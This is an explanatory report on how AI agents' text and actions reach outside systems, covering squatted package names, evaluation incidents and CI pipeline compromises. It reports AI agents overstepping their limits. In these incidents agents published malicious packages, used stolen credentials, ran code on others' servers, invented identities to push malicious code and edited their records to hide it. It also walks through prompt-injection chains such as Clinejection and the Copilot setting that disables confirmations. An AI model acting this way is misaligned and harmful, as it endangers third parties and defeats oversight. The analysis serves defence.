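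Before npx installs a package it doesn't find on the machine, it shows the package's name and asks whether to proceed. When the agent answers this prompt itself, no human makes the decision. Eriksen remarks that the agent agrees, and adds, "So would most people." He is speaking from experience and did not count approvals, but the claim is believable because the prompt shows a name that matches the instructions and doesn't show that the package is a day old or that its publisher has nothing to do with React.

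### The two cases compared

The table applies the five questions to both cases.

| Question | References in llms.txt files | react-codeshift |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the text? | The vendor's staff and their documentation tools | The author of the original commit and everyone who edits a copy |
| What triggers the action? | An agent reads the vendor's documentation during a task | An agent loads the skill for a task |
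| What rights does the acting program have? | Normally those of the user running the agent | Normally those of the user running the agent |
| What does a person see, and when? | At best, a request to run a command that matches the official documentation | At best, a prompt with the package's name |
| Can anyone undo the action? | Removing a package is easy, recovering stolen data is impossible | The same, and faulty copies of the skill remain in other repositories |

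The first question has a broader answer here than it did for LLMMathChain. NVIDIA's rule was to treat a model's output as under the control of anyone who could get text into its input. But whoever registers react-codeshift decides what the command will run without putting any text into the model's input. When instructions refer to outside code, the people with influence also include the current owner of every package and domain mentioned, and anyone who could become the owner later.

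Checking a command against the vendor's documentation is usually sensible, but even users who do this are exposed when the documentation itself contains the faulty name, as in Hertz's survey. The check would have helped with react-codeshift, because that name came from third-party skill files and the real tools have other names.

### Who should fix it

Only the publisher of a file knows which package they meant. A vendor can list every package and domain in its documentation and confirm that it or a known partner owns each one. Eriksen similarly recommends that skill authors check that a package exists and comes from the expected publisher before they publish an npx command. Fewer than 2% of the domains in Hertz's survey had the problem, so the work is modest for most companies.

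Publishers have little incentive to make this check, though, because the malware would run on a customer's machine. Few seem to monitor the files closely. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 hosting-industry companies that publish an llms.txt file, and none had a control that would detect changes to it. Even such a control would miss a hijacked package name, because the file doesn't change when someone registers the name. The publisher has to repeat the check on the names.

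Corrections also fail to reach copies. Clerk could fix its documentation in one place, but whoever wrote the original react-codeshift skills could not edit a hundred forks. Updates that do reach users can be malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code that steals credentials. A user who reviewed such a skill only when installing it would have missed the change.

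The makers of agents are better placed to deal with bad copies, because every command passes through their software, whichever file it came from. TechRadar suggests that agents should stop treating documentation as executable instructions, but doubts that this will happen soon. Taken literally, this would stop coding agents from doing much of what people use them for, and it makes no sense for skills, which are written to be followed. A narrower rule would be to accept the instruction but check the package name. Before installing an unfamiliar package, the agent's software could look up its publisher and age, and show both in any request for approval. A package would be suspicious if it was published that morning but its name was already in last year's documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research had not responded to requests for comment when the first report on the experiment appeared.

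A minimum package age, such as pnpm's one-day default, would have blocked the earliest installations in Hertz's experiment, but here too an attacker can wait until the package is old enough.

Registries, unlike publishers and agent makers, can see repeated requests for a package that does not exist. They could reserve a name once such requests pass a certain level, or warn whoever tries to register it. Eriksen registered react-codeshift by hand, which protected all 237 repositories from that attack without a change to any of them. But each name has to be reserved separately, and a registry would have to distinguish dangerous names from many typing errors and from names that honest developers want to use.

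Publishers should act first, because they can correct their own files today without anyone's cooperation. Registries and agent makers then need to deal with copies and neglected files. Package registries can do nothing about the domains in Hertz's results, which included expired web addresses and abandoned subdomains at hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. Hosting services would have to stop others from claiming a customer's old subdomain, or the agent's software would have to refuse to run scripts straight from the web.

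## Test agents whose output ran on outside machines

Hertz's survey found package names in companies' documentation that anyone could claim. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, claimed such a name during a security test and published malicious code under it. Machines belonging to companies unconnected to the test ran the code.

### A malicious package on PyPI

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environment. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

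Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a model that found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers inside its test environment. The instructions named a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the fictional company's machines would install it. It published the package, but on the real PyPI, where it stayed online for about an hour and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, which exposed credentials that the model used to enter that company's live database.

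The table separates the model's choices from the steps that other software carried out by itself.

| Stage | What the model chose | What happened automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Account | To keep trying until it could register on PyPI | PyPI's sign-up checks blocked some attempts and let one through |
| Publication | To upload a malicious package, in three versions | PyPI made it available to everyone |
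| Installation | Nothing, since it did not pick these machines | 15 outside systems downloaded the package and ran its code |
| Theft | To write code that collected credentials | One scanner ran that code with credentials within its reach |
| Intrusion | To use the credentials on the company's database | The database accepted them |
| Removal | Nothing | PyPI's security systems withdrew the package |

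Nobody decided to run this particular package. Anthropic had let the model act freely in what it believed was a closed exercise, and the scanners' operators had set their software to run whatever appeared on PyPI.

### Scanners that run what they inspect

The July report identified only one of the 15 systems as a scanner. In September Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, who install new packages in sandboxes to see whether they are dangerous. If so, no ordinary programmer installed the package, which fits Eriksen's figures for a new package's first day.

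A package scanner is an unusual implicit actuator because its operators want it to run hostile code. The recent blocks on install scripts can't protect it, since a scanner that skipped those scripts would miss the malicious behavior it is meant to detect. Its safety depends on what the code can reach while it runs. A scanner may need a database for its results, but the package under inspection should never be able to read the database password.

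The automation worked fairly well for everyone else. PyPI removed the package well before a one-day waiting period like pnpm's would have ended. But the organisations affected by this and two similar incidents had not noticed anything before Anthropic reviewed its own records.

### Anthropic's two verdicts on the model

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the prompt had described the environment as a simulation. Early in the run, the model had recognised that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine security certificates on its connections. When the scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

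In September Anthropic withdrew much of this defence and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. In its new assessment, Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased, because it interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that the model was reckless, because it was ready to pursue the task even where this could do harm. The model had committed to the package by about its 70th action and published it around the 1,400th. In between, it spent most of its effort trying to get an account, and at one point it tried to obtain money for a phone number.

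Several experiments support the harsher reading. Anthropic's researchers showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way during the run. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model settled on its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. It stopped uploading by the original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

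Another experiment tested a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the input, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a written rule given only at the start may have little effect by the end. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers inserted their reminders into a run that had already gone wrong.

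In mitigation, Anthropic also says that the model worked alone, stuck to the exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic produced these figures by testing its own models, mostly with other language models as graders. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has signed an agreement to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

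The scanners would have run the code in the same way if the model had sincerely thought that PyPI was a copy, but the model's beliefs affect which fix is needed. If a false belief caused the incident, a correct prompt and a closed network should be enough. A reckless model would also be a danger in tests where the internet is deliberately left open.

### The RubyGems uploads

RubyGems is the registry for packages, called gems, in the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, large numbers of new gems began to arrive. The next day, the registry's staff closed new registrations for four days, and they removed more than 500 malicious packages. The security company Socket examined about 150 of the gems and was puzzled by their purpose. In The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), Socket describes scripts that fetched pages from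 British local government websites, packed them into gems and published them on RubyGems. The pages were already public, many of the gems had few or no downloads, and Socket did not think their maker had designed them to infect programmers.

Four months later, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the uploads to agents that OpenAI was running internally on research tasks. By their count, the agents submitted a first package on 5 May, more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, and another 88 in late May and June.

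The registry automatically published what it received, so the agents could use it to store data. The separate site RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation pages for gems, and the build can run code from the gem. The agents used this to run their own programs on RubyDoc.info's servers and fetch the council pages from there. As with the PyPI scanners, a service that processes every new package ran a stranger's code without anyone looking at it. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post with the same title as the report (Willison, 2026), reproduces a code comment in which one agent described the program as a "malicious crawler".

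Kitts and colleagues also found attempts to steal users' access keys through a then-unreported flaw in the RubyGems server. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July after it was discovered independently. It is unclear whether the agents obtained any keys. If they did, the harm could spread beyond the gems themselves, because whoever holds a key can act on the registry as that user.

Hundreds of the gems had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. This is weak evidence on its own that the agents were OpenAI's, since anyone can type those letters. A detection program classed the code in some gems as written by a model, but that does not identify the company. The overlap with an earlier case is stronger evidence, and Willison considers it the most convincing. In May, agents had taken over a little-used German wiki to exchange answers and techniques, and OpenAI confirmed that they were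 its own. The agents that uploaded gems in June requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and those that uploaded gems in May used the same retrieval methods on similar material.

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet. A spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that they did so to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026). The statement does not confirm the origin of each package, the code that ran on RubyDoc.info or the attempted theft of keys. "Benign" may fairly describe the assignments, but it does not fit running programs on another organisation's servers. Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and conversations with the two services. They had no access to the agents' reasoning and do not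 know why the agents chose this route.

According to people in the Ruby community, OpenAI never told RubyGems who was responsible for the uploads. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the same. Willison points out that OpenAI either failed to find the uploads in its own records after two similar incidents, or found them and kept quiet. Either would be bad for the registry's users, because volunteers and staff who don't know the source of an attack can't ask for the logs that would show what was taken.

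### A spam label and a sceptical maintainer

Model output can also reach an outside system and go no further. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases.

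The site accepted the submission, but a person or a program marked it as spam, so it never reached the police and no investigator spent time on it. The label also helped keep the incident hidden, because the police couldn't complain about a tip they hadn't seen. They learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and only then found the entry in the site's records. Spam filtering limits the damage from a single message but doesn't warn the model's operator that there may be others.

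The other case also involved Mythos 5, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise across seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

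In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. A proposed change does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, so the agent looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press for approval. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The agent also sent files directly to people in the hope that they or their coding assistants would run them. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

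The maintainer had a much better chance of catching the attempt than someone who sees only a package name in an npx prompt, because the proposal contained the code. But one refusal is little evidence of how often such attempts would fail against a tired or hurried reviewer, especially when the agent treats the reviewer as another obstacle.

Anthropic's finding that Claude concealed nothing applies only to the incidents in Anthropic's own tests. But in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody publicly challenged the proposal. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

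### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, when its review first found transcripts in which models may have had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, describes a new classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or reaches the internet unexpectedly, the classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

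The timing of the check matters. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A monitor that checks where traffic goes is harder to mislead this way.

AISI is also adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test and will check that the exercise can be solved by the intended route. AISI had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In its statement on RubyGems, OpenAI promised to investigate further as part of a wider review of its agents.

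The Philadelphia tip needed a different fix, because the task required the live web and nothing had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October along with other cases in which Claude had submitted real forms or worked around restrictions on websites. The company attributes most of these to "persistence", its term for working around an obstacle when the model should stop, and says it is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That suspension does not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where some of the cases occurred.

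## Build and release pipelines: the Cline compromise

Almost anyone can publish a new package on PyPI or RubyGems, but updating an existing one requires the project's credentials. Many projects keep those credentials in a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically runs tests, builds and releases in response to events in a code repository. In February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent. The theft probably began with a language model that the project used to sort its bug reports.

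### What starts a pipeline and what it can reach

GitHub's pipeline system is GitHub Actions. In *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, Owen (2026) explains that a project describes each automated job in a workflow file, which lists the job's steps and the events that start it. When one of those events occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps, many of which are shell scripts.

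Some events come from people the project trusts, such as a maintainer who publishes a release. But on a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report, question or request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code. If a workflow lists these events, a stranger can start a job. The workflow gives permission in advance, so no maintainer decides whether an individual issue should start one.

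Jobs often need credentials. To publish a package, for example, a job has to show the registry that it is acting for the project, usually with a token. A token is a string of characters that works like a password. The runner commonly holds tokens as environment variables, which are named values that programs in the job can read. Thieves want tokens because a single one can let them reach many other machines. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes a program that spread through stolen tokens and ran in more than 1,800 repositories, where it collected pipeline secrets and cloud credentials.

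Workflows also take in a lot of text that outsiders control, including comments and branch names. According to Datadog Security Labs, engineers who carefully check such input in an application often fail to check it in a workflow.

### An agent that sorts issues

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude to triage each new issue by analysing it and writing a first response. Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) reports in *Clinejection* that Cline had configured the software connecting Claude to GitHub so that anyone could start it. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Claude had a shell, tools for reading and changing files, and access to the web.

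Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore send text to a model that could run commands. Restricting the agent to trusted users would have defeated its purpose, because most bug reports on a public project come from outsiders. A triage agent has to read strangers' text, but its operator can decide what else it can do.

Khan, a security researcher, tested the weakness on a copy of the repository. The title of the test issue contained an instruction to install a package before continuing, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's workflow, followed it in every attempt. The package's install script ran immediately, before the model could examine the code. From then on, an attacker would no longer need the model, because their own program would be running on the machine.

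### How a job with few rights could affect a release

Cline had restricted the permissions of the triage job's repository token, and the only other secret the job could access directly was the Claude API key. These permissions alone would have let an attacker run up Cline's Claude bill but not publish anything.

However, the triage job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. A cache keeps files that take a long time to download, such as a project's dependencies, so that later jobs can reuse them. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if the workflow's author never intended to use one. The nightly job loaded its dependencies from this cache, so if an attacker tampered with them during triage, the nightly job would later run the attacker's code on a machine that held publishing tokens.

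GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry. Khan writes that a change to GitHub's cache rules in November 2025 made it much easier to get around this protection.

The tokens Cline used to publish nightly versions could also publish regular releases. Cline distributes its code editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, where a token covers all of a publisher's extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and regular versions of its command-line program as the same package. Anyone who stole the nightly tokens could therefore have sent an update to all users of Cline, which had recently celebrated five million installations.

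### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Cline did not answer a second email a week later or a message to its chief executive on 18 January. Another email on 7 February received only what appeared to be an automatic reply with a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow the same day. It also removed the cache from its publishing jobs and began replacing its credentials. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable".

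Someone else may also have found the flaw. While waiting for a reply, Khan regularly checked the public records of Cline's pipeline and saw that several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February. The failures were unusual and matched the traces of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and released to demonstrate cache attacks. If the intruder came in through the triage agent, Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the report within four weeks of receiving it.

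The blog post cannot have prompted those failures, because they came first. Aikido had also publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, so the idea was already public. The release of Cacheract is harder to defend, since Khan acknowledges that the intruder may have used it.

On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts. Khan forwarded the message to Cline. The next day Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, and that an audit of every release since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised. But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

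### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, the only addition to the previous release was an install script that fetched OpenClaw, a different open-source agent, and installed it for use anywhere on the machine. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it had appeared. Cline revoked the right token this time. The editor extension was not affected.

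The security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) lists the warning signs besides the install script. Earlier releases had come from the project's pipeline with a signed record linking them to the source code, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account without one. npm still accepted it because the token was valid.

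Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people were probably affected, because the count includes automatic scans, and one person's build servers can download the same version repeatedly. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This is independent evidence that the script ran on real machines, but it doesn't show how many.

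The security companies disagree about how serious the result was. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the advisory rates the incident's severity as low. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the release stole no credentials and looked like a demonstration of what was possible. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, because it has broad access to the machine, runs permanently in the background and stays there after the user removes Cline. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but it probably didn't matter here, since the script fetched the newest version more than two weeks after the fix. The milder assessment fits the evidence better, though the intruder could have used the same script to install a program that stole the user's passwords.

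pnpm's one-day waiting period would have worked well in this case, because it would have skipped version 2.3.0 entirely. Unlike the owner of a squatted name, someone who hijacks an established package can't simply outwait the rule, because maintainers and security companies watch its releases.

### The link between the theft and the agent

SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder got the token. The evidence for Khan's route is circumstantial. The nightly jobs failed in a way that suggests cache tampering. The anonymous correspondent claimed to have credentials for npm and OpenVSX, both of which the nightly jobs held, and a week later someone used a working npm token. Tampering with the cache would have required running code in one of the repository's jobs, and anyone could trigger the triage job.

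Khan's tests establish that the weakness was real, and Cline's own account confirms that someone misused the token, but none of this proves that an issue title started the theft. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to know that the intruder used it. The correspondent, the person who tampered with the cache and the publisher of version 2.3.0 may also have been different people.

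### Decisions that nobody made

If the intruder did take this route, text from strangers led to actions first on Cline's runner and then on the machines of people who installed the release.

| Question | Cline's triage job | Installation of version 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the text? | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone holding a valid publishing token |
| What triggers the action? | Someone opens an issue | A user or build server installs or updates Cline |
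| What rights does the acting program have? | Few of its own, plus write access to a cache that the nightly job used | Those of the user or build server |
| What does a person see, and when? | The issue, and later a log of the job | The installation of a program they know |
| Can anyone undo the action? | Cline can replace stolen tokens, provided it finds the right ones | The user can remove OpenClaw, but could not recover stolen data |

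No maintainer approved the install command the model would have written. The nightly job ran on a schedule, and nobody inspected the files it took from the cache. npm checked the token and published the package. Most people who received OpenClaw had chosen only to install Cline.

People made several decisions that mattered, but none of them was to run a stranger's code. Maintainers gave the triage agent a shell, the company left a detailed report unanswered for more than five weeks, and somebody deleted the wrong token.

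Cline had a confirmation gate. It told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each regular release, and that this had reduced its exposure. But the gate controlled only the release workflow, and the stolen token worked from any computer, so the intruder could publish without using the workflow. Such a gate protects releases only if no credential can be used to publish without passing through it.

### Testing the recommendations against the attack

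Khan made three recommendations to Cline, each of which would have interrupted the attack at a different point.

Khan first recommended removing the triage agent's shell and its tools for changing files, leaving it able to read files and make the few GitHub requests that triage requires. This would have blocked the attack at its start, because the model could not have installed a package even if it had tried to follow the false instruction. The agent would have lost little, since it can label an issue or suggest an answer without a shell, though it might have become worse at reproducing bugs, which can require running the program. Removing the shell does not protect whatever the agent can read, however, because the agent could still publish it in a comment.

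Khan also advised against using a cache in any job that can reach publishing credentials. With this change, an attacker could still have taken over the triage job and stolen the key for Claude, but the altered files would not have reached the nightly job. Each build takes a few minutes longer without a cache. The advice is also useful for projects without AI, because a cache can carry malicious code from any compromised job. Cline's regular release workflow already ran without the cache, but the nightly workflow used it even though its tokens were just as powerful.

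The last recommendation was to publish nightly versions under a separate identity, with a separate package name on npm. A thief who stole the nightly tokens could then have attacked only the people who install nightly versions, even if both of the other defences had failed and Cline had again deleted the wrong token. It would not have protected those nightly users, whose machines may well hold the same kinds of credentials as those of regular users.

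If Cline could have made only one of these changes, removing the agent's shell access would have been the best choice, because it blocks the attack before any hostile code runs. But it is also the easiest change to undo by accident, since a maintainer who later wants the agent to run tests may restore access without considering the release process. The other two changes would then limit the damage.

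None of the three deals with long-lived tokens. Trusted publishing, a newer method, lets a pipeline prove its identity to npm for each release, so the project doesn't need to store a permanent token. The sources differ on when Cline adopted it. The advisory presents it as part of the response to the incident, while Likhith writes that all the earlier legitimate releases had used it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also concludes that the intruder used a long-lived token to bypass an existing trusted-publishing process. If so, Cline had adopted trusted publishing but left the old token valid. Trusted publishing wouldn't make the cache safe, since hostile code inside the release job could try to publish while the job is running.

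### GitLost and Comment and Control

An attacker can obtain private data without a shell or a stolen token, as a case from July 2026 shows. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets maintainers describe a task in ordinary prose, which GitHub turns into an automated job for an AI agent. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the security company Noma found a flaw in the feature and named it GitLost. A single crafted issue in a public repository could make such an agent disclose data from private ones. The agent read the private code and pasted it into a public comment.

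Reading files and writing comments are both normal parts of triage, but combining them was dangerous in an agent that accepted text from strangers and could see private repositories. If a comment exposes private code, the organisation can delete it but cannot know who has already copied the code.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma's researchers say no code change can fix the flaw, and that GitHub had not documented it when they published. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. Both explanations can be true because GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore a persuasive issue, but an organisation can keep an agent that reads public issues away from its private code. How much blame GitHub deserves depends largely on how clearly it warns users about giving an agent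 access to both.

In April, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a related attack called "Comment and Control", developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The problem is therefore wider than Cline's settings or one company's model. Anthropic's tool checks code for security flaws, so it has to examine material that may be hostile.

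*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) reported a similar weakness in November in OpenAI's Codex repository, where an agent escaped its sandbox and obtained GitHub tokens.

Researchers demonstrated GitLost and Comment and Control, so these cases are evidence of how many systems share the weakness, not of how often criminals exploit it. According to *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, an automated attacker known as hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for insecure workflows in early 2026, ran its own code through them and stole credentials. StepSecurity, cited by Datadog, found that the attacker ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Orca Security reports that the attacker's one prompt injection, aimed at a workflow that used Claude, failed, so its successes came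 from conventional methods. That single failure is weak evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds, as is Khan's unbroken run of successes, which came from one workflow and one model.

### Pipelines that run strangers' text without a model

A campaign in September 2026 reached pipelines through the same public channels but did not use a language model. The security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, comments and proposed changes in 61 public repositories, including those of the Homebrew package manager and GitHub's documentation. Owen, drawing on a report in The Register, writes that 77 of them appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September. They came from 74 accounts, many of which had a history of genuine work and which the attacker had probably taken over.

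Each post contained a shell command inside a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer reading the post in a browser would see nothing unusual, but a workflow receives the raw text. Some workflows paste a title or comment directly into a shell script before running it, so the shell runs a stranger's commands along with the maintainers' own. The hidden commands were meant to collect the job's environment variables and send them to the attacker.

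Radware found evidence in the logs that the command had run in two cases. It could not establish whether the attacker gained permission to change any code or whether any users received altered software. Two successes in 83 posts would be a low success rate, but the true number may be higher, and a single token from a widely used project could make the attack worthwhile.

The attack depends on a specific mistake in the workflow, which a programmer can correct completely by passing the stranger's text to the script as a value instead of making it part of the script. Parameterised queries apply the same fix in databases. This fix was unavailable for Cline's triage agent because a model has no boundary between instructions and data. An attacker targeting a model also doesn't have to fit a command to the exact wording of a script, since a plausible sentence may be enough.

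Replacing the model with an ordinary script would therefore not have been enough to make Cline's pipeline safe, but it would have made the flaw easier to find and repair. A reviewer can search workflow files for places where outside text enters a script, but has no comparable way to confirm that a model will resist every possible issue title. Radware recommends separating jobs that outsiders can start from jobs with powerful credentials, which protects a project whether it uses a model or a script. Cline would have needed to separate the cache as well as the tokens.

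## Configuration files that programs load by themselves

A programmer's own computer holds many files that work like GitHub's workflow files. Code editors, coding agents and build tools read settings when they start, when someone opens a folder or when a file changes, and some of those settings name programs to run. Editing a text file to add such a setting can have the same effect as typing a command. An agent that may edit files freely but must ask before running commands can therefore cause a command to run without asking.

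### How a settings file can act as a program

Most settings only change how a program looks or behaves, but some contain commands for it to run. The editor VS Code lets a project define tasks, such as compiling the code, and a task can start as soon as someone opens the project's folder. Coding agents have hooks, commands that the agent's software runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. These agents also keep lists of MCP servers, programs that give a model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. If a server runs on the user's machine, its entry in the list contains the command that starts it.

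Some entries don't run anything but set which actions need the user's approval. Changing one of these can let the agent do everything afterwards without approval.

Ordinary source code can also load automatically, as settings files do, because many development tools restart a program whenever one of its files changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, warns in its documentation that an agent's changes might run before the user can review them if automatic reloading is on.

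### Agents that could change their own settings

In the summer of 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws of this kind in Cursor and in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's editors. Both products let their agents write files without asking in the workspace, which is the project folder open in the editor.

| | Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor, CVE-2025-54130 |
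|---|---|---|---|
| File the model could write | The project's VS Code settings | The list of MCP servers | The project's editor settings |
| Program that acted on it | Copilot, which stopped asking for approval | Cursor, which started the listed program | Cursor's editor |
| What the user saw | An edit already saved, then a command running without a request | No request if the file was new, or a request that came too late | No request if the file was new |
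| Fix | Microsoft's August 2025 update | Version 1.3.9 | Version 1.3.9 |

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's account of the first flaw, starts from the observation that Copilot saved its edits to disk immediately instead of holding them for review. The researcher then looked for a project setting that would make this dangerous. One experimental setting, present in the normal version of VS Code, turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. An attack went through these steps:

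1. Copilot reads a source file, web page or bug report that contains an attacker's instructions.
2. The model follows them and edits the project's settings to turn off confirmations. Copilot doesn't ask the user, because it treats this as an ordinary edit.
3. The new setting takes effect at once.
4. The model requests a shell command, and the surrounding software runs it without asking.

In the demonstration, a developer used Copilot's chat panel on a file with planted instructions, and the computer's calculator opened. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version with invisible instructions also worked several times but was less reliable, because models often refused it and VS Code usually warns about unusual characters.

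Copilot's confirmation step for commands was sound in itself, but the model could turn it off through an action that needed no confirmation.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also found it, and Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a copy of the official record, gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, so someone who checked that list alone would not have learned that VS Code, the separate editor used in the demonstration, was exposed.

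Cursor already asked for approval before its agent edited an existing file whose name begins with a dot. Such files usually hold settings. But the agent could create new ones without approval, according to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). If a project had no list of MCP servers yet, an attacker's instructions could lead the agent to create one that named a malicious program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025), the same gap applied to the project's editor settings.

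Aim Security, which found the MCP flaw, describes a different failure. In its account, reported by SC Media, an agent could read a stranger's message through an outside tool and suggest a change to the list of servers. Cursor saved the change to disk as soon as the agent suggested it, and started the new program even if the user then rejected the edit. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Aim as saying that new entries in the global list, which applies to every project, started automatically. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, is closer to NVD's version.

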